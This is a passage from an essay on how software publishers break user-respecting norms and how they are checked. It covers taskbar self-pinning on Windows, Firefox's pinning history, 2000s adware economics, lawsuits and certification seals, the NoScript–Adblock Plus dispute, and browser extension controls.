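Windows lets programs generate clicks and keystrokes because automated testing, remote support and software for disabled users depend on them, so it could not simply ignore a click that no human had made. Generated input passes through the system like input from a real mouse or keyboard, as Chen (2025) explains, but Windows keeps track of which input is generated. One setting, which Chen (2011) mentions, controls whether generated input resets the screen saver.

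Windows could therefore refuse generated clicks on the pin command. But the record shows only where a click came from. If a disabled user asks her software to click "Pin to taskbar" for her, that click looks the same as an unwanted one from an installer. A program can also skip the click and run the menu command directly, or change the stored settings with the user's own permissions. In *It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway* (2023), Chen applies the same reasoning to a security report showing that one desktop program could steal clicks on another's notifications. He first points out that the attacker's program was already running on the user's desktop.

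Windows has one prompt that ordinary programs can't click. When a program requests administrator powers, the screen dims and the request appears on what Microsoft calls the secure desktop, where only trusted system processes may run. This prompt protects the boundary between a user's powers and an administrator's, but pinning an icon needs only the user's powers. Even if Windows used a similar prompt for pinning, a program that already had those powers could leave it unanswered and look for another way to pin the icon.

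One installer found and used the internal functions that Windows itself used for pinning. In *Adventures in application compatibility* (2023), Chen explains that the installer called the fifth function in an internal table and crashed after Microsoft changed what that function expected. Microsoft restored the function's old form so that the installer would run, but made it do nothing and moved the real function elsewhere. In an April 2011 post, Chen had conceded that programmers eventually get around any obstacle, but he thought an obstacle was mainly useful for making clear to them that they were driving around a roadblock. A developer who had to search through Windows' internal tables would have had trouble claiming not to know the rule.

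These contests also deprived administrators of some legitimate controls. A system policy is a setting that lets an organisation's administrators control many computers at once. On an office network, central policies override those on each machine. A home computer usually has no central policy, so a program could promote itself by setting a local one. To prevent this, Microsoft did not provide policies for some parts of the screen, even though an office might have had good reasons to standardise them.

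### One more icon

Contrary to Microsoft's expectations, customers did not abandon these publishers, partly because each offence was small. Few people would give up a program they need over an icon they can remove. Users may also blame the wrong company. Chen (2012) describes a customer who asked whether Windows was turning on a setting that hides the taskbar, when one of the customer's own programs was doing it.

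Software publishers had incentives to favour visible features. Chen suspected that managers pushed these features because "It just works better" was a poor answer when the boss asked what they had accomplished. His colleague Michael Grier observed that few people earn a promotion by stopping a feature. One video card maker's popular add-on delayed the desktop's right-click menu by two seconds to offer settings that most people change once.

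Competition makes restraint harder still. Suppose twenty publishers each have a program on the same computer. Prominent icons bring in extra use worth 50 cents a year in total, split equally among the publishers that have one, and the user loses 5 cents' worth of time and irritation to each unwanted icon. The first publisher to add an icon gains 50 cents, while the user loses 5. If all twenty add one, each gains 2.5 cents and the user loses a dollar. A publisher that then removes its icon gives up its 2.5 cents to its rivals, and the user still has nineteen others. This is a collective-action problem because each publisher gains by adding an icon, but the icons together do more harm than good. As in Friedman and Resnick's game, choices that benefit each player leave the whole group worse off, but here most of the loss falls on users, who have no move in the game.

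In *What if two programs did this?* (2005), Chen asked programmers to imagine what would happen if two programs did the same thing. A colleague had shown him two very popular commercial programs that handled the same type of file. Each kept checking whether it was still the default for that type and, if not, made itself the default again, so the file's icon flickered back and forth. When Chen explained the problem, some programmers suggested that the second program check whether the first was running, forgetting that somebody else would be writing the second program.

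Microsoft also tried to reward good conduct through the market by letting publishers display a Windows logo if their software met its requirements. The Windows 95 requirements included a 32-bit program, support for long file names and an uninstaller. The Windows 7 list added digital signatures and compliance with industry guidelines against spyware. The logo could help honest publishers earn more if customers looked for it in a shop, but it mattered less for free programs that people downloaded. The requirements also dealt mainly with compatibility and clean installation, so a program could meet them and still be a nuisance.

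### How Firefox pins itself

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, discusses much of its development in public, so its records show how a publisher that cared about the norm came to break it. In early 2011, a developer wrote code that found the "Pin to taskbar" command in the user's language and ran it when Firefox became the default browser. In the discussion of Mozilla's *Pin to taskbar when setting as default browser on Windows 7*, a commenter objected and linked to three of Chen's posts. The developer agreed "wholeheartedly that it is a bad idea" but thought it worse to expect users to work out pinning for themselves. He also pointed out that Windows came with Microsoft's browser already pinned.

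The developer had the code pin Firefox only once, whether during installation or an update, so that it wouldn't restore an icon the user had removed. Mozilla also considered asking users first. One comment on its *Add option to Pin to taskbar during installation on Windows 7* reads, "By default I don't think we should just add ourselves." But four years later a user complained, in Mozilla's *Firefox Installer custom Install does not ask for permission for taskbar icon*, that he had declined the desktop and Start menu icons and still found one on his taskbar.

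In 2019, after an experiment, Mozilla decided to pin Firefox to the taskbar on new Windows 10 installations. Mozilla's *Pin FIrefox shortcut on taskbar for Windows 10 users* cites "retention and engagement gains". If the icon had driven many people away, retention should have fallen, so the experiment directly tested Microsoft's old assumption. Among these users, the reputational penalty was smaller than the benefit. The experiment could not measure how much the icon irritated people who stayed, or how much attention other programs lost.

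A Windows 10 update soon broke the method. The command still reported success but no longer pinned Firefox to the taskbar. In Mozilla's *Icon for Firefox is not pinned after installation under Windows 10 v1903*, the developer suggested it might be best "to just give up on this game". Someone later noticed that Opera, a rival browser, could still pin itself. In about 2021, colleagues asked again, this time for a button the user would click. An engineer replied that Windows had repeatedly put up roadblocks and "that's not a game I can personally support playing". Mozilla's *Create API for Windows 10 (v1903+) Firefox to pin itself to taskbar* shows that staff then considered simulated mouse clicks. They later added pinning code for experiments in Firefox 87.

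By Firefox 104, the installer was using such code on Windows 10 and 11. According to Mozilla's *Pin Firefox to the Windows taskbar during install for all Windows versions*, the small installer pinned Firefox without offering a choice. The full installer had a box to untick, which Mozilla's lawyers had required, but only for people who chose a custom installation.

The consent that Windows demands depends on the method and the version:

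| Method | Windows version | Consent that Windows requires |
|---|---|---|
| Running the menu's pin command | Windows 7 to early Windows 10 | None |
| Undocumented interface | Windows 10 from late 2018, early Windows 11 | Usually none, though Mozilla's accounts differ |
| Undocumented interface | Windows 11 version 24H2 and later | Reports success but does not pin |
| Official interface | Later Windows 11 | User must confirm each request |

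Mozilla's documents disagree about whether the undocumented interface triggers a confirmation prompt. *Pin to Taskbar* describes one in later versions of Windows 10 and for a time in Windows 11. Newer notes in Mozilla's source code mention no prompt on Windows 10 or early Windows 11. *Firefox Web Apps Architecture* supports the newer notes, since it tells developers that they can usually pin without a prompt on versions before Windows 11. It adds that they should get the user's permission first, for example through a click on a button in Firefox. For this feature at least, Mozilla asks for more consent than the older system does.

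Microsoft originally offered the official interface only to apps in its newer package formats, and later extended it to ordinary desktop programs. In *A principled approach to app pinning and app defaults in Windows* (2023), the company promised all publishers a common method of pinning. Windows would always show its own confirmation, and Microsoft's programs would use the same method as everyone else's, which partly answered the Firefox developer's complaint. Microsoft's *Pin to taskbar* says that the program must be in the foreground and that publishers should not call the interface from an installer or ask repeatedly. At first, desktop publishers also needed Microsoft's permission to use the interface, but a later build of Windows 11 removed that requirement. A commenter on Chen's post about the crashing installer had predicted that programs would repeat such a request until the user gave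 in. Mozilla warns its testers that if they don't accept the prompt, Windows may block further attempts until it restarts.

This changes the collective-action problem because a publisher that asks permission no longer loses its place to one that doesn't, as long as the other routes stay closed. Microsoft has closed one of those routes, but only for one part of the screen. In *Strengthening Windows trust and security through User Transparency and Consent* (February 2026), Microsoft acknowledged that users increasingly saw programs override their settings or install additional software without their consent. It announced that Windows will ask users, as phones do, before a program can access their files, camera or microphone, or install other software. Microsoft plans to introduce these prompts in phases and has promised that existing "well-behaved apps" will continue to work.

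## Adware and spyware on Windows, 1999 to 2009

Adware companies sold advertising and needed a program on the user's computer to deliver it, whereas the companies that fought over the Start menu wanted people to use their programs more often. The adware program typically tracked which web pages the user visited and opened matching pop-up advertisements. Some programs only reported the user's browsing to a company's server. Many people called all of these programs spyware, but adware companies objected to the label, which also covered programs that stole passwords.

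Few people would have installed adware or spyware for its own sake, so companies bundled it with programs people wanted, such as games, screensavers and file-sharing software. When users complained, the companies pointed to the licence those users had accepted.

### Who paid whom

Claria, which called itself Gator until 2003, gave away a program that remembered passwords and filled in web forms. Its main competitors were WhenU and 180solutions, which became Zango in 2006. Ordinary businesses paid these companies to show advertisements, either directly or through advertising networks. When Claria filed to go public in 2004, it reported revenue of $90.5 million for 2003. Nearly a third came from Overture, Yahoo's search advertising business.

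The adware companies in turn paid the publishers of free programs, often per installation. *A Crawler-based Study of Spyware on the Web* (Moshchuk, Bragin and colleagues) attributes hundreds of millions of spyware installations to the file-sharing program Kazaa alone. The publisher of a free screensaver had no income to lose, so by the deterrence condition almost any payment made bundling worthwhile.

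Users could hurt the adware companies themselves only by removing the software, and to do that they had to know it was there. In 2004 America Online and the National Cyber Security Alliance questioned 329 households and scanned their computers. Four in five of the computers had spyware, but more than half of the people surveyed thought theirs had none.

Zango was fairly open about the bargain it offered. *Zango Inc v. Kaspersky Lab Inc* (2009), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, describes Zango's catalogue of videos, games and music. People could use it free if they installed one of four Zango programs and accepted advertisements while they browsed. Two of the programs also came in a paid version without advertising.

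Direct Revenue, a New York company, treated users much worse. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) describes its software as known to install without consent. The software reinstalled itself after users removed it, sometimes disguised as a printer driver, and deleted competitors' advertising programs.

Several businesses could stand between the advertiser and the user. An adware company might pay a distributor, which then paid smaller affiliates. Some affiliates exploited browser flaws to install the program without the user's consent, as security experts accused Zango's affiliates of doing. The adware company could then blame the affiliate for breaking its rules, and the advertiser could deny knowing of either company.

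### Two crawls of the web

In May and October 2005, Moshchuk and colleagues at the University of Washington crawled the web to measure how many downloadable Windows programs carried spyware. They chose sites from Google's directory and search results in eight categories, including games, celebrities, music and pirated software. They added some random sites and Download.com, a large library of free programs and shareware run by the technology publisher CNET. In each crawl, they covered more than 2,500 sites, following links up to three steps from the front page and collecting the programs they found.

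Each program then ran in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with a fresh copy of Windows XP. A tool imitated a user who agrees to everything, clicking "Next" and "I agree" and typing made-up names where an installer asked for them. The anti-spyware program Ad-Aware then scanned the machine, and the experiment counted a program as clean if Ad-Aware recognised nothing in what the program had installed.

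The share of programs that installed spyware fell from 13.4% in May (2,834 of 21,200) to 5.5% in October (1,294 of 23,694). Most of the drop came from one site, scenicreflections.com.

| Where the infected programs were | May 2005 | October 2005 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| scenicreflections.com | 1,776 | 503 | −72% |
| CNET's Download.com | 110 | 6 | −95% |
| All other sites | 948 | 785 | −17% |
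| Total | 2,834 | 1,294 | −54% |

The share of sites with at least one infected program rose slightly, from 3.8% to 4.4%. In October, one in five game sites had at least one, among the highest rates for any type of site. The researchers found no infected programs on news sites, but those sites offered only 19 programs.

Abusive programs greatly outnumbered openly malicious ones. In May, 91% of the infected programs installed adware and 60% changed the browser's settings, for example by replacing the home page. Keyloggers appeared in 0.04% of infected programs in May and 0.15% in October. About one in ten contained a Trojan downloader, which can later fetch whatever its operator chooses, so some apparently mild infections could have become serious. Even excluding scenicreflections.com, WhenU's software was the most common in both months.

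Moshchuk and colleagues also looked for drive-by downloads, in which opening a page is enough to install spyware. They visited 45,000 pages with an old, unpatched copy of Internet Explorer that refused every request for permission. In May, 690 pages (1.5%) installed spyware anyway. By October, only 37 of those pages still did, and the rate in a new sample was 0.2%.

The browser had the same flaws both times, so fewer pages must have been attacking it. The researchers suggest that anti-spyware tools and automatic updates had left fewer computers to infect, and that lawsuits had discouraged some distributors.

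### What changed at Download.com

Between the two crawls, CNET began scanning the programs that publishers submitted and refusing any with adware or spyware. The share of CNET programs found to be infected fell from 4.6% (110 of 2,370) to 0.3% (6 of 1,944). A general decline can't explain a fall this large, because the number of infected programs on most other sites hardly changed. But scenicreflections.com also improved sharply, and the researchers report no new policy there, so the number on a single site can evidently change a great deal in five months for reasons specific to that site. The case for crediting CNET's scans is that they began between the crawls and targeted the adware and spyware that disappeared.

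The October crawl used newer Ad-Aware signatures, the patterns the program uses to recognise known software, than the May crawl did. When the researchers rescanned October's 1,294 infected programs with the May signatures, they detected only 880. The newer signatures therefore raised October's count, and the fall at Download.com occurred despite this.

The update could have exaggerated the fall if Ad-Aware had dropped a program from its list between May and October, since that program would have counted as spyware in May and as clean in October. The second scan couldn't reveal this, because it covered only programs that October's signatures had already flagged. However, the ten spyware programs that appeared most often in May all turned up again in October, so Ad-Aware had not dropped any of them.

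A bigger problem is that CNET and the researchers may have been looking for the same things, and both would have missed a new spyware program that no scanner recognised. Scanning agent skills has the same problem. The figures also count files, not downloads, so they don't show how many people CNET protected. Some publishers may have offered the same programs elsewhere.

### Deciding what counts as spyware

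A store that refuses spyware needs a rule for recognising it. Anti-spyware companies tried to work together in a group called Coast, but IT World Canada reports that it broke up in February 2005 after 16 months. Its members had conflicting goals and disagreed about admitting companies that had created spyware. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a public interest group in Washington, then brought together security companies, academics and consumer groups in the Anti-Spyware Coalition.

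The coalition settled its definition that October. It covered technologies that publishers deploy without appropriate consent or in ways that impair users' control over their experience, privacy and security, over what runs on their computers, and over the use of their personal information (The Register, 2005). Any adware company could claim that its licence provided "appropriate" consent, so the definition alone could not resolve many disputes.

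The coalition's more specific risk model rated installing a program without permission and intercepting e-mail as high risk, changing the browser's home page as medium, and collecting data through cookies as low, according to BetaNews' *Coalition Posts Spyware Risk Guidelines*. The model also graded consent. According to News On 6's *Anti-spyware coalition publish guidelines on risks*, clearly labelled, separate downloads earned high marks and programs that buried their behaviour in legal language earned low ones, so clicking "I agree" still counted for something, but for much less than the adware companies wanted.

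The model also rated advertisements by how clearly they identified their source program. According to MediaPost's *Anti-Spyware Group Issues Final Guidelines*, those that identified it clearly were low risk and those that didn't identify it at all were high risk. This was a sensible test, because someone who sees an unlabeled pop-up may blame Windows or the website on the screen and leave the adware installed.

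Critics feared that developers would adjust their programs to fall just outside any published definition. The Anti-Spyware Coalition tried to avoid this by leaving some latitude, and each security company could still decide how much weight to give each behaviour. This made the rules harder to game, but two products could classify the same program differently. According to *Anti-Spyware Coalition Reaches Important Milestone*, by 2007 the coalition had added best practices and a procedure for resolving conflicts between anti-spyware companies' products.

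### A seal that attracted the wrong sites

Other organisations certified websites as trustworthy. The best known, TRUSTe, charged up to $7,999 a year for a privacy seal that a company could display on its site. Several adware companies obtained one. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman names Direct Revenue, eZula and Hotbar among them, and recalls that TRUSTe's newsletter advertised eZula's certification days after he had reported that eZula's software was installing itself without consent.

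To find out whether these were exceptions, Edelman compared TRUSTe's members with ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company on whose advisory board he sat. SiteAdvisor's automated systems installed the programs that websites offered and scanned for spyware. They also entered a new e-mail address in each sign-up form and counted the messages that followed. Among roughly half a million popular sites, SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of those with a TRUSTe seal (50 of 924) as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of those without one.

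Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, which occurs when an offer disproportionately attracts the people its provider least wants. Annuities, for example, attract people who expect to live long. A well-known, honest site gains little from a seal because users already trust it, while a dubious site may gain a lot. If the certifier checks carefully, the dubious site fails and wastes its effort. But if the certifier mostly accepts what applicants say about themselves, the seal costs both sites about the same, and the dubious one has more reason to buy it.

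Bayes' rule gives the condition for a useful seal. Let *s* mean that a site has the seal and *t* that it is trustworthy. Seeing the seal should make a user more confident only if

P(*s* | *t*) > P(*s* | not *t*),

so trustworthy sites must be more likely than untrustworthy ones to have it. In Edelman's data, 874 of 516,183 trustworthy sites had the seal, about 0.17%. Among untrustworthy sites the figure was 50 of 13,198, about 0.38%. A user who knew these numbers should have trusted a site slightly less after seeing TRUSTe's seal.

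TRUSTe had little financial reason to be strict. It earned a fee from every member and, in Edelman's account, nothing from rejecting an applicant. He counted 3,416 user complaints since January 2003, none of which had led TRUSTe to require a change from a member. He also found that TRUSTe had revoked two certificates in ten years.

Users should eventually have learned to ignore such a seal, but they may learn slowly. Reputable companies had founded TRUSTe, and later members could profit from the early members' good reputation. The historical figures fit this account. SiteAdvisor's later ratings classed none of the 28 members in January 1998 as untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 members in January 2006. For this comparison, Edelman had to assume that the early members had not changed their behaviour since 1998.

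The 3.4% covers all of TRUSTe's members, while the 5.4% covers only those on the list of popular sites. The full membership looks better, but Edelman gives no comparable figure for less popular sites without a seal. He also checked whether certified sites did worse only because they were more complex and gave SiteAdvisor more to fault. Among sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms, the negative association was weaker but still statistically significant.

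BBBOnLine, a competitor that belonged to the Better Business Bureau, a long-established consumer complaints group, had stricter requirements and did better. Applicants had to be members of a local bureau and have a satisfactory complaints record, and SiteAdvisor rated only three of the 287 certified sites as untrustworthy. That is too few to establish that the seal was informative, and among the more complex sites the estimated association between certification and trustworthiness was negative, though not statistically significant. The strict checks also created a backlog of applicants, and BBBOnLine later closed its privacy programme to new ones.

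TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion when he published an early version. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. It also argued that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy, which was the subject of TRUSTe's certification. The objection to the comparison was fair, since a site could describe its data collection accurately and still offer a program full of adware. But few users would have understood a seal about trust so narrowly. A reader commenting on the reply complained that TRUSTe had repeatedly treated software as outside its scope without explaining this on its website.

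TRUSTe added that Direct Revenue and another company that Edelman had criticised were no longer members, and that a third had been listed as a member by mistake. Edelman replied that Direct Revenue had held its certificate for at least eight months, and that the third company's sites had been on the list for at least 17. TRUSTe planned a separate certification for downloadable software, in effect admitting that its existing seal did not fully cover such software.

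### Suing the people who block

Adware companies also sued to protect their reputations. In 2003 Gator sued PC Pitstop, a small website that tested people's computers, for calling Gator's software spyware. They settled, and PC Pitstop took down the pages that criticized Gator. A critic with little money might well give in to such a suit even if the criticism was accurate, and that could deter other critics.

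Security companies had more to lose, because a court might order them to stop blocking a program as well as to stop criticising it. In 2007 Zango sued PC Tools and Kaspersky, whose software blocked its programs. Zango said Kaspersky's product kept showing warnings even after users had chosen to ignore them. People who tried to download Zango's software could click "Allow", but they then got a second warning and the installation failed. Zango said McAfee, Norton and Webroot, by contrast, told users about its programs and let them decide.

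A court refused to order PC Tools to stop. Kaspersky won more broadly under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 statute best known for protecting websites from liability for what their users post. Section 230 also protects companies that give people the technical means to block material that the company or the user considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable".

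Zango argued that Congress had meant to protect services that carry content, and that Kaspersky was overriding its customers' wishes. In June 2009 the Ninth Circuit ruled that the statute covered blocking software too. Kaspersky's customers had chosen to install its software, and those who disliked its decisions could switch to another product. The judges did not decide whether Zango's programs were objectionable, because Zango had raised that argument too late in its appeal.

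Judge Raymond Fisher agreed with the result but worried that a company might use the same protection to block a competitor, or to block things out of spite. Users who didn't know about the blocking could not respond by switching products. He gave the example of a browser that secretly removed search results critical of its maker.

A similar case reached the same court ten years later. Malwarebytes and Enigma both sold security software and had not flagged each other's programs for eight years. In late 2016 Malwarebytes widened its definition of a "potentially unwanted program" to include programs that users did not seem to like, and began flagging two of Enigma's. Enigma called this an attack on a competitor, while Malwarebytes said that Enigma frightened people into buying its products. In the Ninth Circuit's *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc.* (2019), two of the three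 judges held that the immunity does not cover blocking for anticompetitive reasons. The third found no such exception in the statute.

The majority still thought that adware could count as "otherwise objectionable", so the ruling left most of Kaspersky's victory intact. The case continued, and according to Winston & Strawn's *Potential Lanham Act Reverberations* (2023), the appeals court then held that "malicious" and "threat" were statements of fact that a competitor could challenge under false advertising law. In *Enigma Software Group USA LLC v. Malwarebytes Inc* (2024), the trial judge in the Northern District of California allowed Enigma's claims to proceed. Goldman, in *This Case Keeps Wrecking Internet Law*, predicts that most security companies will never again flag another security company's product, even when the product deserves it.

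These rulings decided whether Enigma could sue, not whether its programs deserved the label. They would not have helped Zango against Kaspersky, because the court did not see the two as competitors, although one of Zango's four programs was a spam blocker. A future adware company could add a security tool to its products and claim to compete with the company blocking it.

### Regulators and advertisers

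In November 2006 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, settled with Zango. The company paid $3 million without admitting wrongdoing. It also had to get express consent before installing its programs and give users an effective way to remove them. It could no longer show advertisements through software it had controlled before 2006, except Hotbar. This restriction threatened Zango's income more directly than the payment did, because the company lost part of its existing audience.

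Penalties could be small compared with the profits. Direct Revenue agreed to pay the FTC $1.5 million in 2007, and Commissioner Jonathan Leibowitz objected that its owners would keep more than $20 million. New York's attorney general had sued the company in 2006, but a judge dismissed the case in 2008, partly because users had accepted the licence.

New York had more success with the advertisers. In January 2007 Priceline, Travelocity and the phone company Cingular settled with the state over advertisements they had run through Direct Revenue's software. Each paid $35,000 or less, a trivial sum for a large company. But they also promised to investigate how a company delivered advertisements before hiring it and every quarter afterward, which made it harder for them to claim ignorance.

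Advertisers were a better target because they had far more to lose than adware companies did. Few users had chosen Direct Revenue's software, so a scandal could hardly drive them away. But Priceline depended on people choosing it over other travel sites, and adware supplied only some of its advertising. SC Magazine's *CSIA* reports that Leibowitz had suggested a year earlier that the FTC publicly name legitimate companies connected with nuisance software, which would have threatened their reputations without a lawsuit.

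### Why the companies closed

Claria announced in March 2006 that it would leave the adware business. This was before the FTC settled with Zango and before New York settled with the advertisers, so neither settlement can have caused Claria's decision, though it may have seen such actions coming. Direct Revenue closed in October 2007, while New York's case against it was pending. Zango's lenders took it over in April 2009, two months before it lost its appeal against Kaspersky. Zango had borrowed heavily and failed during a deep recession, so debt may have mattered as much as any campaign against adware.

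Blocking tools probably did the most damage to adware companies. In a brief supporting Kaspersky, the Anti-Spyware Coalition (2008) and its allies cited a 2007 survey in which more than 80% of US internet users said they had installed anti-spyware software. Zango blamed Kaspersky and similar products for its loss of customers between March and June 2007, but it was suing Kaspersky and so had a reason to blame them. The FTC's order against Zango also became final on 7 March that year, so some customers may have left because they could finally uninstall Zango's software.

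Adware companies' bad reputation hurt them mostly through these tools. For years, people disliked adware but could not identify or remove it, and the companies still grew. Once users could install a program that did both, their dislike cost the companies money. The law helped by protecting the tools' makers and giving advertisers a reason to ask questions. It is unclear how many advertisers left as a result.

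Part of the business also moved to cookies, which let advertising networks follow people from site to site without a program on their computers. In *Applying the FTC's Spyware Principles to Behavioral Advertising* (October 2007), the Center for Democracy & Technology, which had convened the coalition, was already asking the FTC to look at this kind of tracking.

Bundling continued after the companies that had made it notorious were gone. In 2011 Download.com, which had kept adware out since 2005, began wrapping other publishers' free programs in its own installer, which offered users toolbars. Gordon Lyon, who wrote the network scanner Nmap, protested publicly when he found it among them.

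## Browser extensions

Toolbars like those Download.com bundled ran inside the web browser, as did thousands of small programs that people chose to install to block advertisements, check their grammar or save their passwords. Browser makers also ran the main stores for these extensions, so they could inspect an extension before users got it, which Microsoft could not do with most Windows software.

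### Firefox and its trusted authors

Mozilla put almost no limits on extensions when it released Firefox in 2004. An extension had the browser's own powers, so it could read any page, rewrite any menu, open files on the disk and alter other extensions. The main safeguard was a team of reviewers, many of them volunteers, who examined extensions submitted to Mozilla's store. Most extensions consisted of readable JavaScript in a zip archive, so any programmer could inspect the code.

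According to *The Firefox extension war* (Edge, 2009), the store approved updates automatically, without review, once an author had earned enough trust. One trusted author was Giorgio Maone, whose extension NoScript stops web pages from running scripts unless the user allows them. This prevents many attacks and, as a side effect, hides most advertising.

Maone's own income came from advertisements on NoScript's website. The extension opened a page there after each update, about once a week, and its default list of permitted sites included his domains and Google's advertising service. Another popular extension, Adblock Plus, threatened this income because it blocks advertisements using lists of filters. Its author, Wladimir Palant, had suggested that the maintainers of one list, EasyList, add a filter for Maone's sites. Palant says in *Attention NoScript users* (Palant, 2009) that NoScript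 had for years used a trick to stop Adblock Plus from working on those sites.

The filter appeared in mid-April 2009. Maone changed his site to get around it, an EasyList maintainer called Ares2 tightened the filters, and the two kept countering each other's changes until visitors using EasyList could no longer see the NoScript download links. Baxter (2009), a long-time NoScript user, called the filters reckless in *Latest NoScript version (1.9.2) breaks Adblock Plus* and recalled that EasyList's previous owner had at first resisted singling out such a small site.

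Maone then retaliated by adding undisclosed code to NoScript 1.9.2 that disabled parts of Adblock Plus. Within days users reported glitches to Palant, who traced them to NoScript. When he confronted Maone and cited the store's policy, Maone withdrew the code, but version 1.9.2.3 added a list of exceptions to Adblock Plus that let the advertisements through. Maone disclosed the change in NoScript's description because Palant had insisted, but the extension made it without users' permission. Users could switch the list off, but if they deleted it, it came back when Firefox restarted, and it stayed even after they uninstalled NoScript.

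On 1 May Palant published an account of what had happened. He doubted that blocking such lists in Adblock Plus would help much, since any installed extension "has the privileges to do anything". When readers urged him to have Adblock Plus ask users before accepting a list, he replied that NoScript could simply remove the prompt.

His post drew 248 comments before he closed them. Many readers said they had uninstalled NoScript, and one posted commands for unpacking the hidden code. Nils (2009), writing on the website of another Firefox extension, DownThemAll, called for a public apology. Maone stayed up all night to finish version 1.9.2.5, which asked users whether they wanted to keep the list. Minutes later he replaced it with 1.9.2.6, which deleted the list "permanently and with no questions asked", according to the changelog he posted in luntrus's thread *Like to hear this first hand*.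 In a long apology published on 4 May, he wrote, "I know I've done something horrible" (quoted in Claburn, 2009, *NoScript Developer Apologizes For Meddling With AdBlock*).

Maone rejected one accusation, that he had obfuscated the code. Replying to a user called mh on NoScript's forum, he said that he had encoded only some text, to hide it from the filter list's maintainer, and that he had acted "out of anger and hurry, rather than greed". If so, the deterrence condition would not have predicted his behaviour, since someone weighing the consequences would not have risked a reputation built over years for advertisements on a few websites.

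### The "No Surprises" rule

Mozilla proposed a new rule in *No Surprises* (2009), on the day of Palant's post. Under the rule, an extension could change the home page, search settings or another extension's settings only if the change related to its core function. The extension's description had to disclose the change, the user had to opt in, and uninstalling the extension had to restore the original settings.

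Commenters immediately found problems with Mozilla's proposed rule. If an extension changed the home page and the user later chose a third one, restoring the original would undo the user's own choice. Michael Kaply, an extension developer, pointed out that many extensions made their money by changing the search engine. Other commenters wanted a sandbox instead of a policy. Mozilla adopted the rule with slight changes and later extended it to any unexpected feature that could compromise privacy or security. Adopting the rule did not ensure compliance, however. A later commenter complained that updates to two Firefox themes had installed a search extension without warning.

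The NoScript dispute is the clearest success of an informal norm among browser extensions. Maone published under his own name and depended on users who could uninstall it in seconds. Palant, whom he had wronged, could read his code and had a large audience. But Mozilla could also have removed NoScript from its store, and Palant credits pressure from the store's staff for the final retreat. Maone had also announced the version with the prompt before Palant's post. The outcry probably sped up his retreat and led him to remove the list completely and apologize.

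The dispute over advertising on Maone's websites continued after these events. In 2011, users in *EasyList blog*, a forum thread started by Eice (2011), discussed a new complaint that Maone was getting around the filters on his sites.

### Mozilla's signature

Many publishers had no reputation with Firefox users to protect. Their extensions arrived with Windows programs and never passed through Mozilla's store. Softpedia's *Mozilla's new policies shoud mean clearer notifications for users* reports that some installers placed their own messages over Firefox's consent screen. Mozilla's *Add-on Guidelines Update* (2014) made clear that "setting protectors" were unacceptable. These were system services that came with an extension and stopped other extensions, and sometimes the user, from changing the search settings back.

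Mozilla could blocklist an offending extension, and Firefox would then disable it. But the blocklist identified extensions mainly by an ID that the publisher chose, so a publisher could return with a new ID, much as people had renamed Trojan horses to get past the Dirty Dozen list.

In 2015 Mozilla began to require its own signature on every extension, including those from outside its store. Publishers could still distribute extensions from their own websites, but they first had to submit them to Mozilla for mostly automatic checks. An ordinary code signature identifies the publisher, whereas Mozilla's meant that Mozilla had received the file and let it through. Signing did not limit what the extension could do once it ran.

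Mozilla removed most of those powers in November 2017, when Firefox stopped supporting the old kind of extension. The new kind can use only a defined set of functions, modelled on Chrome's, and cannot reach into the browser's internals, the user's files or another extension's settings. These limits would have blocked what NoScript did in 2009. They also broke extensions that depended on functions the new system lacked. In *taking a break from adblock plus development*, Palant (2017) wrote that the move had inevitably damaged his extension's quality and reputation. He understood Mozilla's motives but thought it had rushed, and he admitted he had grown "irrationally attached" to the old technology.

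The signing system failed in May 2019, when Mozilla let a certificate behind its signatures expire. Copies of Firefox around the world rechecked their extensions, found the signatures invalid and disabled the extensions. Tor Browser, a version of Firefox for people who need anonymity, lost NoScript, the extension it relied on to block dangerous scripts. HotHardware's *Mozilla Apologizes For Breaking Firefox Add-Ons* quotes Mozilla's admission that "an error on our part" had stopped existing add-ons from working.

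BetaNews' *Mozilla promises to delete private data collected by Firefox fix* reports that users could get the first fix only by letting Firefox send usage data to Mozilla, which many had turned off for privacy reasons. Mozilla promised to delete the data it had collected. No extension author had misbehaved, but a single oversight at Mozilla disabled almost everyone's extensions at once, a kind of failure that informal norms avoid because they don't depend on one organization.

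Central review can also treat an individual developer unfairly. In 2024 Mozilla flagged uBlock Origin Lite, an ad blocker by Raymond Hill, and disabled every version except the first. A few days later it told Hill that the decision was incorrect and restored the extension. gHacks' *Mozilla's massive lapse in judgement causes clash with uBlock Origin developer* (2024) reports that Hill had by then moved the Firefox version to his own page on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code.

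### What a Chrome extension may do

Chrome has limited what extensions can do since it first supported them in 2010. Each extension contains a file called a manifest, which lists the permissions it needs. As Hsu, Tran and Fass (2024) explain in *What is in the Chrome Web Store?*, some permissions cover browser functions, such as managing downloads. Others, called host permissions, cover websites. An extension can request access to one site or, with the entry `<all_urls>`, to all of them. It can then insert a script that reads and modifies pages on those sites.

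When a user installs an extension with access to every site, Chrome warns that the extension can read and change all the user's data on all websites. The warning is accurate, but it doesn't help the user tell a good extension from a bad one. A grammar checker has to read what people type on any site, and it may have to send the text to its publisher's server for analysis. A malicious extension can use the same two operations to copy someone's private messages. The browser can detect that an extension read the text and contacted a server, but not what the publisher does with the text afterwards. Blocking either operation would also break the legitimate grammar checker.

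The sandbox still protects the files on the user's disk, but much of what people want to protect is now on web pages. An extension that can't open a folder of tax records can still read those records when the user views them on an online tax service. Browsers normally stop one website from reading another, but an extension with permission to access every site is exempt from that rule. In the deterrence condition, this permission leaves most of *G* in place.

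Some extensions can work with narrower permissions. A screenshot tool can use activeTab, which gives it access only to the current page after the user clicks its button. This doesn't work for an ad blocker, which must act before the page appears.

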